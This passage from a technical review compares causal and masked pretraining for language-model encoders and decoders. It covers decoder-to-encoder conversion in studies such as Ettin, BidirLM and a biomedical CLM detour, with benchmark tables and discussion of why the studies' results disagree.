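| 21,000, then 21,000 | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| 32,000, then 10,000 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
| 42,000, then 0 | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

Using CLM for about the first quarter gives the best score in every group. Even with three-quarters CLM, the model roughly matches pure MLM.

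The size of the gain is less certain. The MLM baseline masks 40% of tokens, but at this model size, masking 20% did better in three of the four groups. Compared with the best MLM model in each group, the quarter-CLM mixture leads by 2.8 points in finding answers and by only about 0.3 in the others. This comparison is strict because the team did not tune the masking rate for the mixture.

Each combination also had only one pretraining run. The 1-billion-parameter MLM models with masking rates of 20%, 30% and 40% averaged 68.4, 62.0 and 70.3 in finding answers. The dip at 30% has no obvious cause and is larger than the mixture's 5-point gain over its baseline. There is therefore good evidence that some initial CLM does no harm, but weaker evidence that it helps much.

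The second experiment is closer to what developers do in practice. It took two finished 610-million-parameter models, one trained with CLM and the other with MLM, and trained both further with MLM for up to 22,000 steps (52 billion tokens).

| Task group | MLM model | MLM model, further MLM | CLM model | CLM model, further MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 87.0 | 87.5 | 83.6 | 88.4 |
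| Labelling names | 92.2 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Finding answers | 62.8 | 67.7 | 42.1 | 66.6 |
| Retrieval | 79.6 | 80.5 | 76.2 | 80.7 |

The further training helped the CLM model much more, and it finished ahead in every group except finding answers. Some of its large gain came from undoing the harm of finetuning with an unfamiliar mask. That doesn't explain its final lead, since both models had by then trained with bidirectional attention. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude that converting an existing decoder is currently the best way to get a strong encoder.

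### Converting the Ettin models

Weller and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with their matched Ettin pairs. They continued training each finished decoder with bidirectional attention and MNTP, masking 15% of tokens, for 50 billion tokens, or a third as many for the 1-billion-parameter model. The table compares the converted decoders with the original decoders and the encoders.

| Parameters | Retrieval: decoder | Retrieval: converted | Retrieval: encoder | MNLI: decoder | MNLI: converted | MNLI: encoder |
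|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 37.7 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| 400M | 39.9 | 41.4 | 42.2 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 91.3 |
| 1B | 41.7 | 43.2 | 43.4 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 91.8 |

Conversion closed about two-thirds of the retrieval gap on MS MARCO for the 400-million-parameter decoder and nearly all of it for the largest decoder. It hardly helped on MNLI, where the two larger models got slightly worse. A native encoder with 400 million parameters still beat a converted decoder with 1 billion, 91.3 to 89.0.

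The team also converted the encoders into decoders with CLM. At 68 million parameters, the converted model matched the native decoder on the generative average, but the native decoder's lead grew to 4.0 points at 400 million and 6.8 at 1 billion. The largest model's shorter training may explain part of the increase. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, the converted 1-billion-parameter encoder scored 18.9 and the native decoder 32.0.

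Results on individual tasks suggest that further training with CLM taught the encoder to handle ordinary prompts but did much less for its recall of facts. On SciQ, its score rose from 64.5 with the mask-token workaround to 93.1 after conversion, almost level with the native decoder's 93.8. On TriviaQA, it rose only from 7.6 to 13.1, far below the decoder's 29.3. The smaller gain on TriviaQA fits Samuel's suggestion that masked pretraining stores fewer facts in the weights.

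The converted encoder was worse than the native decoder at some tasks, but it did better on a set of MMLU questions, where it scored 37.0 and the decoder scored 27.0, close to chance.

### Why the two studies disagree

Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of training. They think CLM still has an advantage at 100 billion tokens because it has more supervised tokens, but that an encoder can overtake it over 2 trillion tokens, and that a short conversion can't make up the difference.

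If this is right, starting with CLM should help less as training gets longer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran their mixtures for three training lengths, which allows a partial test. The table shows the gain over pure MLM from using CLM for about the first quarter of training.

| Total training | Classification | Labelling names | Finding answers | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28B tokens | +0.6 | +0.6 | +2.3 | +5.0 |
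| 52B tokens | +0.2 | +0.5 | +3.0 | −0.3 |
| 100B tokens | +0.9 | +0.9 | +5.0 | +0.3 |

The retrieval gain shrinks, as the token-budget explanation predicts, but the other gains do not. They could still disappear with longer training, since these runs are at most a twentieth as long as Ettin's. The token budget is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation.

The studies also differ in the share of training used for conversion. Both used about 50 billion tokens, but that was a third of all training in one study and about 2% in the other. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also tested a conversion of only 2,000 steps, or 4.5% of the total. The converted model then trailed the MLM model with the same extra training by 1.7 points in classification, 1.9 in retrieval and 15.7 in finding answers. Both studies therefore find that the converted decoder stays behind when the conversion is short relative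 to pretraining.

The masking rate widens this difference. At 40%, 52 billion tokens of conversion contain about 21 billion supervised tokens, whereas Ettin's 50 billion at 15% contain 7.5 billion. The largest Ettin model learned from about 2.5 billion. A higher masking rate might have helped the Ettin decoders, but it seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because conversion raised their MNLI scores by at most half a point at any size.

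Finetuning was also much shorter in the study with 38 models than in Ettin. On MNLI, its 1,000 steps of 32 examples cover less than a tenth of the training set, while the Ettin team tried between one and four full passes. Short finetuning favours models that adapt quickly, and initial CLM seems to make models easier to finetune, so longer finetuning might reduce the converted models' advantage.

The two studies also address somewhat different practical questions. Ettin's results favour native encoders when a developer can train one on as much text as the decoder. Often that isn't possible, because decoders are larger and were trained on far more text than any available encoder. For this reason, Weller and colleagues accept that converted decoders will probably remain the best option at large sizes. They expect a 3-billion-parameter encoder would beat the converted 7-billion-parameter decoders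 at the top of embedding rankings, but they did not train one.

### A causal detour for a finished encoder

CLM can also help a model that starts and ends as an encoder. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) adapts encoders to biomedical text by switching them to CLM with a causal mask, then back to MLM with bidirectional attention. The final MLM phase is a tenth as long as the CLM phase. The baselines train on the same text for the same number of steps but use MLM throughout.

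For French, they started from ModernCamemBERT, a French version of ModernBERT. In the model with 150 million parameters, trained on 11 billion more tokens, the detour raised the average score on eight tasks from 58.9 to 61.6. In the model with 350 million parameters, trained on 27.5 billion more tokens, it raised the average from 63.0 to 64.2. Most of the improvement came from classifying long clinical documents, and the scores for labelling medical terms hardly changed. In English, the gains were only 0.3 to 0.8 points over 11 tasks.

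Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the smaller English gain to ModernBERT's original training data, which probably included biomedical text. The French model had been trained on little such text and had more to learn. The English results also fit the idea that CLM helps most when there is little training text, since the smaller model's gain fell from 0.5 points after a 10-billion-token main phase to 0.3 after 50 billion. Even so, the French results show that CLM can help an encoder that doesn't start from random weights.

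To find where the benefit arises, they froze parts of the smaller French model during the CLM phase. The model has 22 layers.

| Training | Average over eight tasks |
|---|---|
| MLM throughout | 58.9 |
| CLM detour | 61.6 |
| CLM detour, first 8 layers frozen during CLM | 59.3 |
| CLM detour, middle 7 layers frozen during CLM | 61.2 |
| CLM detour, first 8 layers frozen during the return to MLM | 61.2 |

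Freezing the first layers during the CLM phase removed most of the gain, but freezing the middle layers hardly mattered, so the first layers must change during that phase for the detour to work. Consistent with this, the detour model's internal vectors in the first eight layers differed from the MLM model's at least five times as much as those of two MLM models with different random seeds differed from each other. The difference remained even when the return phase was as long as the CLM phase.

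Touchent and de la Clergerie suggest that CLM has this effect because it computes a loss on every token, while the MLM baseline computes it on 30% of tokens in its main phase. Their explanation fits CLM's early lead in the 38-model study, but they did not vary the number of supervised tokens separately from the attention mask and the objective.

They also tried the reverse on Gemma 3, a causal decoder with 270 million parameters, by training it with MLM and then returning it to CLM. Much less of the change in its internal vectors survived the return to CLM. CLM's loss on every token may erase earlier training more thoroughly than MLM's loss on 15% of tokens. The experiment measured only the internal vectors, so it doesn't show whether an MLM phase improves a decoder's performance. It also compared models from different families and in different languages.

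### Forgetting during conversion

Converting a decoder can damage the capabilities it gained in pretraining, especially when the developer doesn't have the original training data. *BidirLM* (Boizard, Deschamps-Berger et al., 2026) studied this with small Gemma 3 and Qwen3 decoders. It first separated the steps of the LLM2Vec recipe, using 10 billion tokens for masked next-token prediction (MNTP) and 3 million text pairs for contrastive training.

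Switching to bidirectional attention only at finetuning improved token labelling and retrieval but made the models worse at XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI, and at Seahorse, a summary-rating task. Training with MNTP first improved the models on all the tasks. Gemma gained 0.8 points on XNLI and 9.0 on Seahorse, and Qwen gained 2.7 and 8.4.

For ready-made embeddings, contrastive training beat MNTP by more than 13 points on MTEB, but on its own it made the models worse at some finetuned tasks. MNTP followed by contrastive training matched or beat either alone. Many recent embedding models skip the masked phase, and Boizard and colleagues argue that this lowers performance after finetuning.

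The XNLI gains contrast with Ettin's lack of progress on MNLI. Qwen3 had been pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, so a short conversion can help with this kind of task even after very long causal pretraining. But there is no encoder with the same size and training data as Qwen3, so the gains don't show whether a converted model can match such an encoder.

Longer conversion on English text caused forgetting. Between 10 and 30 billion tokens, Gemma lost 7 points on Arabic retrieval and 2 on XNLI in Arabic. Qwen lost 1.5 points on judging mathematical solutions and 2 on searching code. Boizard and colleagues found two remedies:

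- Averaging the converted model's weights equally with those of the original decoder recovered much of the loss without further training. It added about 6 points on Arabic inference and code for Gemma, and 4 on mathematics for Qwen. Simple averaging works here because conversion moves the weights only a short distance.
- Replacing 20% of the English text with other languages, mathematics and code also limited the forgetting. Combining this with averaging gave the best results overall.

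The finished BidirLM models compare well with native encoders after finetuning. The 0.6-billion-parameter version beat EuroBERT, an encoder of similar size, by more than a point on a multilingual set of tasks. Researchers can also use averaging to reuse specialised decoders. For example, a converted Qwen3 was averaged with a version built to detect unsafe text. After brief finetuning, the result scored more than a point higher at detecting unsafe text than the other versions tested.

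Boizard and colleagues tested only how well the models represent text, images and sound, so it is unknown whether averaging also preserves the ability to generate text. Ettin provides some evidence of a loss. After conversion with MNTP, the 1-billion-parameter decoder's generative average fell from 59.0 to 52.5, and its TriviaQA score fell from 29.3 to 14.9. These scores overstate the damage if the mask-token workaround partly caused the drops. Restoring the causal mask before testing would better measure how much ability the model lost.

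A developer who needs both prompting and embeddings can avoid the loss by keeping the original decoder. This takes little extra storage with the method in *LLM2Vec*, which trains only a small set of added weights. Switching those weights off and restoring the causal mask recovers the original model exactly, so one large network can serve as both decoder and encoder, with the added weights active only for embeddings.
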